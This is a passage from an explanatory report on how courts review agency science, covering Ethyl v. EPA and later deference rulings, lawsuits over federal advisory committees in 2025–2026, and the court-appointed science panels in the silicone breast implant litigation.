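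The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1976. The next year Congress changed the wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", which made the majority's reading explicit. Later evidence also favored EPA. A federal health survey found that average blood lead levels in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, while refiners were using progressively less lead.

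### Bazelon and Leventhal

Wright had said that judges should not review such a decision as "the chemist, biologist or statistician" that they were not qualified to be, but he still examined the medical evidence in detail in his opinion. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) observed that the judges' opinions covered the full range of possible judicial responses to a precautionary rule. Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal both voted with Wright, and each wrote separately about how closely judges should examine the science.

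Bazelon thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges is dangerously unreliable". He wanted courts to make the agency disclose its data and methods, let critics challenge them, admit what it did not know and answer serious objections. He thought this process would bring out mistakes, and that scientists, the public and Congress could then judge the substance better than a court could.

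Some judges had gone further. Judge Henry Friendly wrote in a 1972 environmental case that he seriously questioned "whether much remains for a reviewing court" once an agency had followed the required procedures in good faith. Janis quotes the remark in a law review article on environmental impact statements and points to Leventhal's criticism of it.

Leventhal summed up his reply as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He argued that Congress had told courts to overturn irrational decisions, and that a judge cannot recognize one without understanding what it is about. Judges routinely learned enough engineering to decide patent cases, and reviewing an agency was less demanding because the judge needed only enough background to follow the agency's reasoning.

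The Ethyl case gives Bazelon some support, as a little scientific knowledge does seem to tempt judges to do the agency's job. Wright and Wilkey both studied the record closely and drew opposite conclusions. Leventhal himself thought the panel had replaced EPA's scientific judgment with its own. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had similar trouble thirty years later. In *Ecology Center v. Austin* (2005), its judges faulted the Forest Service for relying on soil estimates that the agency had not checked at the site. In *Lands Council v. McNair* (2008), the full court overruled that decision and said judges should not "act as a panel of scientists".

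But Bazelon's approach also requires judges to learn some science. Suppose a critic objects that a study of blood lead tested the wrong people, and the agency replies that the sample was adequate. A judge who knows nothing about sampling can confirm that the agency replied, but not whether it answered the objection. Leventhal thought no review would be better than a "charade" that gave an agency a court's approval without any real check. He had the better argument on this point. However, his approach depends on judges stopping once they understand the agency's reasoning, and only a higher court can make them stop.

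Leventhal (1974), in *Environmental Decisionmaking and the Role of the Courts*, had already proposed giving appellate courts scientific aides to help judges understand the methods and technical data in a case. Like a law clerk, an aide would leave the decision to the judges.

The proposal addresses Bazelon's worry about ignorance but revives the main objection to technical advisers, that the parties cannot correct advice they do not hear. The problem is worse on appeal, because there are no witnesses whose testimony could expose an aide's mistake. A court could solve much of this problem by having the aide put the explanation in writing and letting both sides comment. Appellate courts did not adopt the idea as a general practice.

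The Supreme Court soon limited Bazelon's approach as well. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), a case about nuclear licensing, it reversed an opinion by Bazelon and held that judges generally may not require procedures beyond those in a statute or the agency's own rules. Courts could still demand an adequate explanation. *The Resource Allocation Role of Reviewing Courts* describes how this demand developed as agencies replaced trial-like hearings with informal rulemaking. Judges required agencies to disclose the documents behind a proposal and respond to criticism in detail, then tested the agencies' reasons against those documents. This practice combines elements of both men's approaches.

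### Why a court's own panel has little to do

When a court reviews an agency's decision, it normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the studies, comments and other material the agency had when it decided. If the record does not support the decision, the judge sends the matter back to the agency rather than holding a trial to find the right answer. When GAO, the audit agency of Congress, considered the case for a separate environmental court, it said that the judges' main role was to decide whether EPA had followed a reasonable process, and that they did not determine scientific validity.

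A neutral panel that answered the scientific question afresh would therefore be deciding something the court is not supposed to decide. The panel's disagreement with the agency would not make the agency's conclusion unreasonable. If the panel found new evidence, the agency could fairly object that nobody had submitted it in time.

*Asarco v. EPA* (1980) limits how judges can use experts when reviewing an agency's decision. A trial judge had heard expert testimony about an EPA order to a copper smelter and used it to decide that the order was unsound. The Ninth Circuit said that he could hear experts to understand the technical background, or to find out whether EPA had overlooked something important, but not to decide whether EPA was right. The ruling leaves room for a technical adviser who explains the record, but very little for a science panel of the kind judges appoint in injury cases.

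Outside experts have somewhat more scope when plaintiffs ask for a preliminary injunction. The judge must then decide whether the plaintiffs will suffer irreparable harm while the case continues, and the agency's record may contain nothing about that. Judges accept sworn statements about such harm from outside the record, so a neutral expert could help them assess it even if the legality of the agency's decision depends on the record alone.

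The Supreme Court increased the agency's advantage in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived radioactive waste would never leak into the environment once it was sealed underground. No permanent repository existed, and some of the waste would stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Bazelon had written the appeals court opinion striking down the rule.

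The justices unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions at the frontiers of science, where a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential". She also gave three reasons specific to the case. The commission used the assumption only for a limited purpose in licensing, had openly considered the uncertainties, and had offset them by deliberately overestimating other releases, including the gases that would escape before the waste was sealed. An agency that concealed its doubts or never examined them would have a weaker claim to deference.

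Courts deferred to an agency that acted against an uncertain danger in Ethyl and to one that counted an uncertain danger as zero in Baltimore Gas, so this deference does not favor caution. If someone sued over a catastrophic risk that an agency had studied and dismissed, the court would defer to the agency in the same way, and most strongly where the science was least settled. The plaintiff would do better to argue that the agency ignored a way the catastrophe could happen, because a court can check that against the record without making its own prediction.

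### What Loper Bright changed

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had told judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they no longer have to follow it just because the text is unclear.

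The decision did not extend to scientific findings. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the Administrative Procedure Act requires deferential review of agency policymaking and factfinding. If Ethyl came up today, the judges would decide for themselves whether "will endanger" includes a significant risk. If they decided it did, they would still ask only whether EPA had reasonably found that leaded exhaust posed such a risk.

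In practice the two questions can be hard to separate. Whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is a "danger" depends on both the word's meaning and a judgment about what risks are tolerable, and each side will frame the question to get the standard of review it wants. Congress can also expressly leave such judgments to an agency. Under *Loper Bright*, a court then determines the limits of the agency's discretion and checks that the agency acted reasonably within them.

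In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that judges should still defer to agencies on technical matters. The D.C. Circuit had required more analysis in the environmental review of a proposed railway in Utah. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and told judges to give agencies substantial deference about which effects to study and in how much detail.

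### When an agency's own panel binds it

Although a court can rarely bring its own scientists into such a case, the record may already include advice from the agency's scientists. Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977 to review EPA's limits on common air pollutants. Its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. EPA may reject the committee's advice, but if a proposed standard differs from it in any important respect, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to explain why.

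Judges can enforce that duty without settling the science. The committee had recommended lowering the annual limit on fine soot particles from 15 micrograms per cubic meter to 13 or 14, but in 2006 EPA kept it at 15. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the standard back because EPA had not adequately explained how the old limit protected public health. The court left the choice of limit to EPA, which eventually set it at 12, stricter than the committee had originally advised.

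The committee had less influence in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). It had recommended an ozone limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, and EPA had set 0.075. The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's public-health limit, partly because the committee had not made clear whether its range was a scientific conclusion or a policy judgment about how much protection people should have. EPA must give scientific reasons for rejecting a scientific conclusion, but its own judgment can prevail on policy. Arnold Brown had drawn the same distinction in the Reserve Mining trial by answering separately as a scientist and as a physician. A panel that wants its advice to carry weight in court would do well to make this distinction clear.

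An agency that dislikes its panel's advice may find it easier to change the panel than to reject the advice. In 2017 EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees. Courts ruled against the policy in 2020, and EPA abandoned it. In January 2025 EPA dismissed all the members of its clean air advisory committee.

### Lawsuits over who sits on the panel

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates groups that advise the president or federal agencies. It requires these groups to be open and their membership to be "fairly balanced" in points of view and for the work they have to do. The act does not cover experts whom a judge appoints. In two cases in 2025 and 2026, plaintiffs used the act and trial courts ruled against the government.

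The first concerned the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The committee's recommendations affect which vaccines insurers must cover. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members and announced the first replacements two days later. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

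The federal trial judge's March 16 ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), found that the plaintiffs would probably win on both points. The committee's charter called for expertise in vaccines or immunization, and at most six of the fifteen current members appeared to have meaningful experience of that kind. Recruitment had traditionally taken about two years, but this time it took less than four months even on the most generous view, and the government had not explained why it ignored its own procedures. Murphy also held that the CDC could not bypass the committee, and that even if it legally could, it had given no reason beyond a presidential memorandum for abandoning a decades-old practice.

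The ruling shows how hard it is to separate procedure from substance. To apply the requirement of fair balance, Murphy had to decide what counted as vaccine expertise, though he did not decide whether any vaccine was safe. One member, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, both within months of his appointment, and Murphy thought this probably was not enough. He acknowledged that better evidence might show that the members were more qualified, but the government had relied mainly on short biographies from the committee's website.

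Murphy suspended 13 appointments, all the new committee's votes and the January changes to the childhood schedule. He refused to pick acceptable members himself, because choosing a lawful committee was the agency's job. In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal*, government lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

The government appealed only the part of the ruling about the appointments. At the hearing on October 6, 2026, Chief Judge David Barron of the First Circuit appeals court in Boston said the order did not explain why the law authorized or justified blocking the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and had canceled two meetings. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *American Academy of Pediatrics et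 al v Kennedy et al*, listed no decision as of October 23.

Those lost meetings are a drawback of the remedy, since a court that suspends a badly chosen panel cannot easily replace it with a good one. The administration could also give advice without the panel. In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* described the order as a response to the legal setback.

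The second case concerned the Climate Working Group, five scientists handpicked by Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Their July 2025 report went against the broad scientific consensus by questioning how severe global warming would be (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026). EPA allegedly used the group's work to justify its proposal to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025, arguing that the Energy Department had run the group in secret.

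The government replied that the group had met only to exchange facts or information, which the act exempts from its usual requirements. Judge William Young rejected this defense in September, Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported. In his final judgment of January 30, 2026, he declared that the act had applied to the group and that the government had since remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information by releasing the records. He also dismissed EPA from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that it had broken the law, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

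The climate plaintiffs therefore won a declaration and the documents, while the vaccine plaintiffs got the committee's votes suspended. Murphy could suspend the votes because they had legal force of their own. The climate group had produced only a report, and anyone who wanted to stop EPA from relying on it would have to challenge the rule EPA based on it.

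## Silicone breast implants: two panels of neutral scientists, 1996–1999

When women began suing the makers of silicone breast implants, no agency had decided whether the implants caused disease, so judges had no official finding to review. In 1996 two federal judges each appointed four scientists to examine the evidence. Judge Robert Jones in Oregon used his as technical advisers to help him decide whether the plaintiffs' experts could testify. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama appointed his as Rule 706 experts, who wrote a report and then testified on video for trials nationwide. The two panels reached much the same conclusion. Jones's panel took about four months and cost $76,000, while Pointer's took three years and cost more than $2 million, including its lawyers.

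The fullest account of both panels is *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), an evaluation for the Federal Judicial Center. The researchers followed Pointer's panel for two years, but they interviewed the people in the Oregon case only after the ruling, when everyone knew who had won.

### What the women claimed

Companies had sold implants since the 1960s, when the government did not regulate them. Around the end of 1991, a new commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the manufacturers 90 days to produce evidence of safety. According to the Manhattan Institute, they hastily assembled data that fell far short of showing it. At about the same time, a San Francisco jury awarded one woman $7.34 million. The American Medical Association (2010) attributes the wave of lawsuits that followed to public opinion and aggressive lawyers, helped by "silicone doctors"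 who had minimal evidence. There was little evidence of harm, but after some thirty years of sales the manufacturers also had little evidence of safety.

In June 1992 the federal cases went to Judge Pointer as a multidistrict litigation, which grew to more than 27,000 cases by October 1999. Women filed about 440,000 more claims under a proposed national settlement.

According to Jones's opinion in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996), the plaintiffs' theory was that silicone escapes from an implant when the shell ruptures, or seeps through an intact shell in tiny droplets. It would then spread through the body, partly inside the immune cells that clear away foreign material, and break down along the way into more reactive chemicals. These would provoke the immune system into attacking the woman's own tissues.

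With one possible exception, the plaintiffs in the Oregon cases had not been diagnosed with a recognized autoimmune disease of connective tissue, such as lupus, scleroderma or rheumatoid arthritis. They said they had an "atypical connective tissue disease", whose symptoms included muscle and joint pain, headaches, rashes and trouble concentrating.

Those symptoms are common in women without implants, and they overlap heavily with those of chronic fatigue syndrome and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain. No test or distinctive sign could identify silicone as the cause, so a doctor could not tell from examining one sick woman whether her implants were responsible. The only way to find out whether implants caused these illnesses was to compare large groups of women with and without them. Many cases therefore depended on general causation, which is whether silicone could cause these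 illnesses in anyone. If it could not, every claim of this kind failed. Claims for local injuries, such as a ruptured implant or painful scar tissue around it, did not depend on the answer.

### Oregon: four advisers for one judge

In January 1996 Pointer sent about 70 cases back to Oregon for trial, and Jones took charge of them. The plaintiffs asked for a day of scientific tutorials, which convinced Jones that he needed help. The defendants then filed 25 motions to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on whether implants caused disease.

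Judge Jones appointed his first cousin Richard Jones, a retired professor of biochemistry, as special master to find advisers. The lawyers did not object, but a judge who wants a panel to look independent would do better not to appoint a relative.

The professor started with about 75 names. Most of the people he contacted were interested but too busy. Toxicologists were especially hard to find because many had worked for the manufacturers, and he never recruited one. A prominent Oregon rheumatologist had written in the local newspaper that implants did not cause connective-tissue disease, and most of the others in the state had endorsed the statement, which ruled them out. He therefore recruited a rheumatologist from Seattle, Robert Willkens. The other advisers were epidemiologist Merwyn Greenlick, immunologist Mary Stenzel-Poore, and chemist Ronald McClard.

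In August 1996 Judge Jones held a four-day hearing on the science, with one day for each field. The parties' experts presented their views, and the lawyers, Jones and the advisers questioned them. Jones allowed no evidentiary objections and no questions about bias or who had funded the research. McClard joined after the hearing and had only a few weeks to catch up.

Jones then gave the advisers five questions about the party experts' opinions:

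1. Did the expert use reasoning and methods that scientists in the field generally accept, or that otherwise qualified as scientific?
2. Were the data reliable?
3. If studies of human populations were missing or inconclusive, what other evidence could justify a conclusion "to a reasonable medical probability"?
4. Did the methods and data support the expert's conclusions?
5. Did the data apply to the disease in dispute? For example, did studies of recognized diseases say anything about an atypical one?

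The fourth question confused the advisers. The Supreme Court had said in *Daubert* that judges should examine an expert's methods and leave the conclusions alone, and the plaintiffs' lawyers insisted on this. The distinction made little sense to the scientists, since someone can apply a good method badly or conclude too much from the results. Jones agreed with them and decided to check every step, including the conclusions. The Supreme Court took a similar view a year later in *Joiner*.

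The advisers worked separately and did not see each other's reports. Stenzel-Poore was the most critical. Silicone gel could strengthen rodents' immune response to a substance when researchers blended the two. But the animals did not develop autoimmune disease, except for one strain of rat bred to be prone to arthritis. She thought it took "a substantial leap of faith" to infer disease in women from these results. Willkens considered a silicone-related disease a reasonable hypothesis that nobody had properly tested. He pointed out that the proposed symptoms were mostly subjective and that the plaintiffs' doctors had not found consistent physical signs.

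The other two reports were more favorable to the plaintiffs. McClard had not seen a clear demonstration that silicone turned into silica in the body, an important link in the plaintiffs' theory. He also had strong reservations about some of the other chemical studies, but concluded that their methods were appropriate and that the plaintiffs' chemists could properly base their opinions on them. Greenlick went further than McClard. He thought that the defense's epidemiologist and the plaintiffs' epidemiologist, David Goldsmith, had both interpreted the same 16 studies legitimately, and that accepting testimony from both would be appropriate.

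Jones had not planned to let the lawyers question the advisers, and he had told Stenzel-Poore so when she agreed to serve. The plaintiffs asked for the protections of Rule 706, and he granted some of them. He put the advisers' assignment in writing, communicated with them on the record and held a hearing three days after the reports came in. At the hearing, the lawyers could question the advisers only about the scientific basis of the reports. One plaintiffs' lawyer remembered having half an hour with them. One of the advisers thought the lawyers should have had a proper deposition.

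### Why the risk had to double

Jones excluded Goldsmith's testimony despite Greenlick's report, because he applied a legal test that Greenlick thought scientists should not use. Oregon law required plaintiffs to show that implants had more likely than not caused their illness. Jones held that, for evidence from a population study, this required a relative risk above 2.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 women without implants develop a disease over some period, and that the relative risk for women with implants is RR. Then 10 × RR of every 10,000 women with implants will develop it. Ten of them would have become ill anyway, so implants account for the remaining 10 × RR − 10. As a share of all the cases among women with implants, that is

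(10 × RR − 10) / (10 × RR) = (RR − 1) / RR

The share is more than half only when RR is greater than 2.

| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 women with implants | Cases due to implants | Share due to implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

The top row shows the result of the largest study before the court, which Hennekens and colleagues published in 1996. It covered about 400,000 women, more than 10,000 of whom reported having implants. It was the only one of the 16 studies to find a statistical link with disease. Based on its figures, there was about a one-in-five chance that implants had caused the connective-tissue disease of a woman who had both.

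Goldsmith had testified that he put the chance of a causal link with atypical disease at less than 50 percent. He changed his mind after seeing the summary of a new study with a relative risk of 2.27. Jones was right to give that study little weight, because it included only three women with breast implants, its data were still unpublished, and it reported no significant association with silicone breast implants.

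The threshold is more open to argument. It is designed for deciding whether a substance caused one person's disease. A relative risk of 1.5, if it is real and not the result of a flaw in the study, is enough to show general causation, meaning that the substance causes disease in some people. Under the rule, though, all 15 women in the table's second row would lose, including the five whom the implants had harmed. At a relative risk of 3, all 30 could win, including the ten who would have become ill anyway.

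Greenlick also objected that a relative risk is an average, and some women may face a much higher risk than others. His other objection was that the Hennekens study measured recognized diseases, whereas most plaintiffs claimed an atypical one. If silicone slightly raised the risk of recognized diseases, it might raise the risk of the atypical disease more. He did not say that anyone had shown this, but he did say that a scientist would not throw away a result of 1.24 because it was below 2.

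Jones accepted that a lower figure could matter if an expert explained why a particular plaintiff differed from the average woman in a study. None of the plaintiffs' experts had tried to do this, so his ruling on the evidence in front of him is easier to defend than the general rule.

On December 18, 1996, Jones excluded all the testimony linking implants to disease throughout the body. He excluded the chemists because evidence of how silicone behaves in the body cannot by itself show that it causes illness. In two of the four fields, the judge kept out testimony that his own adviser had considered largely sound. He later told Hooper and colleagues that all four reports had reached essentially the same conclusion, that the evidence was unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with what Greenlick wrote. Several plaintiffs' lawyers noticed the conflict, and Sanders and Kaye (1997), in *Expert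 Advice on Silicone Implants*, also found gaps between the judge's reasoning and the reports.

Sanders and Kaye expected the decision to have limited influence, because it depended on the particular witnesses these plaintiffs had hired, and another court could hear better ones. The two sides reacted more strongly. An executive at one of the defendants called it an "extraordinary, major blow to plaintiffs' lawyers", while a New York lawyer for women with implants complained that the judge was "playing super scientist". Jones postponed the effect of his ruling until Pointer's panel had reported. The cases settled in the meantime, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

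### Why the plaintiffs wanted a national panel

A manufacturer had suggested a national panel in 1994, but Pointer refused because he thought it would be expensive and new research would soon make its findings outdated. By 1996, two federal judges in New York and Jones in Oregon had started looking for neutral experts. The two sides had also reversed their positions, and the committee of lawyers who ran the plaintiffs' side of the MDL now asked Pointer to appoint a national panel.

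The plaintiffs' lawyers worried that local panels would spread and that the manufacturers' national legal teams would overwhelm local lawyers. They also trusted Pointer to be fair. One lawyer called the request "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive."

The manufacturers objected, mainly arguing that an MDL judge manages cases before trial and has no power to create evidence for use at trial. They had also spent money on the proceedings in New York and Oregon and did not want to start again. Pointer answered that an expert must be appointed before trial to be useful there, and that MDL judges routinely supervise the collection of trial evidence. The objection surprised him, and he wondered in a footnote whether the manufacturers actually wanted the panel. The New York judges stopped their own search and waited for his panel.

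### Choosing four scientists without ties

Pointer adopted the selection panel the New York judges had set up, made up of a law professor, a mathematician and a physicist with a law degree. He added two doctors and Richard Jones, who had just done the same job in Oregon. The six spoke by phone with hundreds of scientists over six months. They wanted active researchers, preferably full professors, who knew the relevant field but had never studied implants or taken a public position on them.

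The selectors modeled their conflict-of-interest form on one from the National Academy of Sciences. It covered financial interests, research funding, public statements, and friends or relatives involved in the litigation. One candidate said by phone that he had no conflicts, then declined to sign the form because he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee. The selectors also sold their own shares in the companies.

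The search produced four people:

- Betty Diamond, an immunologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine
- Barbara Hulka, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina
- Nancy Kerkvliet, a toxicologist at Oregon State University
- Peter Tugwell, a rheumatologist at the University of Ottawa

All four had turned the job down at least once. The selectors had told candidates to expect four to six hours a week for about a year.

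Excluding everyone who had worked on implants made the panel look impartial, but it also left the members to learn the subject from the beginning. The parties sent them more than 35 feet of documents. At Pointer's urging, each side then ranked its best articles, which most members found very helpful. The panel also heard from the parties' experts at two conferences. One defense lawyer noticed that these experts were more candid in front of distinguished colleagues than they had been with lawyers.

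In written instructions, Pointer asked the panel to what extent existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants caused or worsened recognized connective-tissue diseases, atypical versions of them, or disorders of the immune system. He left out local injuries. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could responsibly disagree with the panel, which was useful because a judge deciding whether to admit a dissenting expert needs to know more than the majority's view.

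### The findings of November 1998

The members had expected to write separately, but they agreed so closely that they combined their work into one report of four chapters. They found no reliable scientific basis for claiming that implants caused any of the diseases on Pointer's list. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) summarizes the chapters.

Kerkvliet reviewed the animal research. Only 2 of 17 animal models of autoimmune disease showed any effect of silicone, and the evidence that it made the disease worse in those two was weak and preliminary. Diamond reviewed studies of women's immune systems. Many of them had serious flaws, such as unsuitable comparison groups, and together the studies did not show that implants altered the immune system as a whole.

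Hulka pooled 20 epidemiological studies, grouping them in different ways to see whether the result changed. The estimates varied, partly depending on whether she included the Hennekens study, but she found no meaningful or consistent link between implants and connective-tissue disease. Her analysis had enough data to detect relative risks of about 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the disease, which is below the doubling that Jones required.

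Tugwell looked for links between implants and 24 recognized diseases and 48 symptoms. He found no appreciable association with any of them, but the result for symptoms was much weaker than it sounds. There were no data for 25 of the 48. For another 17, no study had found a statistically significant increase, and for the last 6 the studies disagreed. He could not test the proposed atypical disease because its definition included having an implant, so women without implants could not serve as a comparison group.

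One plaintiffs' lawyer objected that Pointer had let the members use their own fields' standards of proof, which are stricter than the civil standard of more likely than not. Arnold Brown's testimony in the Reserve Mining case shows how much the choice of standard can matter. The stricter standards probably did not change this panel's answer for recognized diseases, because the pooled data could have revealed a fairly small effect. For the symptoms without data, the panel had no basis for an answer under either standard.

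A 13-member Institute of Medicine committee was also studying implants for Congress, with a broader assignment that included cancer and local injuries. It found the panel's conclusions well supported and generally agreed with them, though it caught a small error: the panel had described one study's result as statistically significant when it was not. The committee was more concerned about ruptures, repeat operations and other local complications, which Pointer had told his panel to ignore. A British government review had independently reached conclusions similar to the panel's a few months before the panel reported.

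Later research has found some links between implants and illness but has not established the plaintiffs' theory. Researchers using Israeli health records reported in 2018 that nearly 25,000 women with implants had about 22 percent higher odds of an autoimmune or rheumatic diagnosis than similar women without them. That increase is far below a doubling, close to the Hennekens result, and about the smallest effect Hulka's analysis could have detected. It may reflect other differences between the women. Doctors have also linked implants, mainly those with a textured surface, to a rare lymphoma that the panel had no reason to consider. In 2021 the FDA required a prominent warning that mentions the lymphoma and says that implants have been associated with symptoms such as fatigue and joint pain, although nobody has established an individual woman's risk.

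### Scientists under oath

Several members thought their job ended with the report and were surprised to learn that they would have to testify, though Pointer's original order had said so. In February 1999 lawyers questioned them in a conference room in Atlanta. Each side had up to three hours with each witness and had to submit its questions in advance.

The plaintiffs asked for the members' notes, drafts and messages to one another. The manufacturers said these should stay private, like an arbitrator's deliberations. Pointer disagreed, because the members were witnesses, not judges. But he thought most of the notes were worthless to the lawyers, and he told one member to spend no more than a couple of hours looking for hers. When another member objected to handing over notes made in the margins of articles, he let two lawyers from each side see them and required a good reason for using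 anything they found.

Some of the scientists were indignant. One said that a report should be judged on its scientific merit. Another had overwritten each draft so that there would be no earlier versions to hand over, as Pointer had advised the members to do. Overwriting drafts protects an expert from awkward questions, but it also destroys the record of how the conclusions changed.

The depositions led to a dispute over one member's contacts with the manufacturers. Before his appointment, he had disclosed that a manufacturer gave $5,000 to a professional conference he was organizing. The plaintiffs discovered that he had not disclosed $500 from a second manufacturer. That company had also paid him $750 to attend a half-day meeting, and one of its foreign subsidiaries was funding work by a statistician on his team. None of this concerned implants. A week before the final depositions, the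 plaintiffs asked Pointer to dismiss the entire panel and withdraw its report.

Pointer refused, finding that the member's work was unbiased and that the member had reasonably thought such contacts were allowed. Pointer had forbidden the members to discuss implants with the companies but had deliberately left them free to deal with the companies on other subjects, since a ban would have ruled out many of the best-qualified academics. The form had told members to notify the selection panel of any changes, but that panel no longer existed by then. Nobody had screened the statistician.

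The member was furious about the publicity and wrote to Pointer reserving the right to resign if anyone asked him about it. Pointer let the plaintiffs ask anyway, because Rule 706 gives them the right to cross-examine. The member eventually answered every question. In his ruling, Pointer described a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who judge research by what is in the paper, and lawyers, who want to know about the researcher's motives.

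The sums were small, and his decision to keep the panel seems right. It was arguably more worrying that another member had discussed the disputed studies with a scientist who was a paid consultant for a manufacturer, and had suggested the scientist as a speaker at one of the panel's conferences. She did not know about the consulting work. A form that covers only the experts' own interests cannot prevent such contacts.

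The final depositions took eight days in April 1999. Each panel member gave a lecture with slides and was then questioned by both sides' lawyers. One lawyer asked a witness whether she took her Hippocratic oath seriously. Pointer left most objections to the later trial judges because he could not predict what each would allow a jury to see.

### What each panel cost

| | Oregon | National panel |
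|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Experts' role | Technical advisers | Rule 706 experts |
| What they produced | Four separate reports for the judge | A joint report and video testimony |
| Questioning by the parties | One short hearing | Two rounds of depositions |
| Time | About 4 months | About 3 years |
| Experts and their selection | $76,000 | $940,000 |
| Lawyers for the experts | None | Over $1.1 million |

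The federal judiciary paid about $734,000 of the national panel's $940,000 cost, and the parties paid the rest and also paid the lawyers. The judiciary refused to pay for the Oregon advisers, partly because it feared that other judges would set up local panels that duplicated or contradicted the national one. The parties in Oregon had contributed their first $20,000 expecting to get it back.

The national panel cost about $78 per case, including the lawyers, compared with nearly $1,100 in Oregon, but it still cost more than it needed to. Pointer had planned to give the panel an administrator, but the parties objected, so nobody was in charge of dividing up the work or assembling the report. He appointed a lawyer to represent the members and pass on messages. The lawyer wanted them to speak to each other only on a special telephone line with someone from his office listening, so that he could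 claim the conversations were confidential. The members soon gave up on this and called each other directly. Most members thought firmer deadlines would have let them finish in a year.

Before Pointer's panel had reported, Reisinger (1998) compared the two approaches in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels* and preferred Oregon's. She argued that a panel advising a judge at a preliminary hearing leaves the parties in control of what a jury hears. That is true when some of the evidence reaches a jury, but in Oregon none of the evidence on disease did. The advisers therefore influenced the decisive ruling, and the plaintiffs had much less chance to challenge them than under Pointer's procedure. The national panel's depositions were slow and expensive, but the plaintiffs discovered the conflicts of interest through them.

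### Settlements and second thoughts

Pointer intended the video testimony to be the panel's main product and the report to be a step toward it, but the report became the main product. One panel member said of the recordings, "I see them sitting on a shelf." Editors were still working on them in March 2001, after spending about $165,000, and most of the cases had settled by then.

The report affected settlements almost immediately. Pointer told the evaluators that cases kept settling at about the same rate but for less money, because claims of disease throughout the body had dropped out of the negotiations. One legal scholar thought that even waiting for the panel had helped push the plaintiffs into a $3.2 billion settlement with Dow Corning, a bankrupt manufacturer. It is hard to be sure how much of this the panel caused, since other studies were producing similar findings.

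Judges also began citing the report, usually along with other research, when they excluded the plaintiffs' experts. Two law professors, Laurens Walker and John Monahan, argued in 2000 that courts were using it inconsistently, which might discourage judges from appointing similar panels. Their example was a case in which the judge had not let the jury hear the panel's findings, and the jury had reached a verdict that contradicted them. Hooper and colleagues replied that the judge later overturned the $10 million award because it had no reliable scientific basis, and that the worry seemed unwarranted. Their reply addresses the example, but it rests on only a handful of decisions. It also doesn't refute the professors' underlying point, because trial judges did not have to use the panel's work, and the parties in that case went through a whole trial before the judge overturned the verdict.

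Lawyers' opinions of the panel depended largely on whether it had helped their side. Defense lawyers said that it gave judges without scientific training the confidence to rule. Most plaintiffs' lawyers, whose own committee had asked for the panel, thought that it had failed to resolve the science. Some said that its members had ignored important studies, or that they should have considered women whose symptoms disappeared after surgeons removed their implants. In Oregon, Willkens had explained that such reports proved little because they had no comparison group and patients often feel better after an operation whether or not it treated the cause. Even a defense lawyer on the winning side in Oregon wanted clearer rules for technical advisers.

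Hooper and colleagues advised judges to use a panel only in exceptional cases and to consider whether one expert would do. A judge who does want a panel should decide what it is for before inviting anyone, and tell candidates from the start if they will have to testify. Most of the other suggestions address things that had gone wrong in one or both cases:

- Put the questions and the rules about outside contacts in writing, and provide a way to clarify them.
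- Define conflicts of interest precisely, screen the experts' assistants too, and name someone to receive reports of new conflicts.
- Give the parties a chance to object to candidates.
- Appoint a chair, and set a budget and deadlines.
- If the experts need a lawyer, spell out what the lawyer is supposed to do.

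## Panels created by settlement: the DuPont C8 panel and the rejected Roundup panel

The national implant panel's report was not binding, but a settlement can make a panel's findings binding if both sides agree in advance to accept them. DuPont and residents of the Ohio Valley did this in 2004 over a chemical called C8, and the panel's findings allowed more than 3,500 lawsuits to go forward. In 2020 Bayer proposed a similar panel for the weedkiller Roundup, but its supporters withdrew the plan after a federal judge questioned whether it was fair or lawful.

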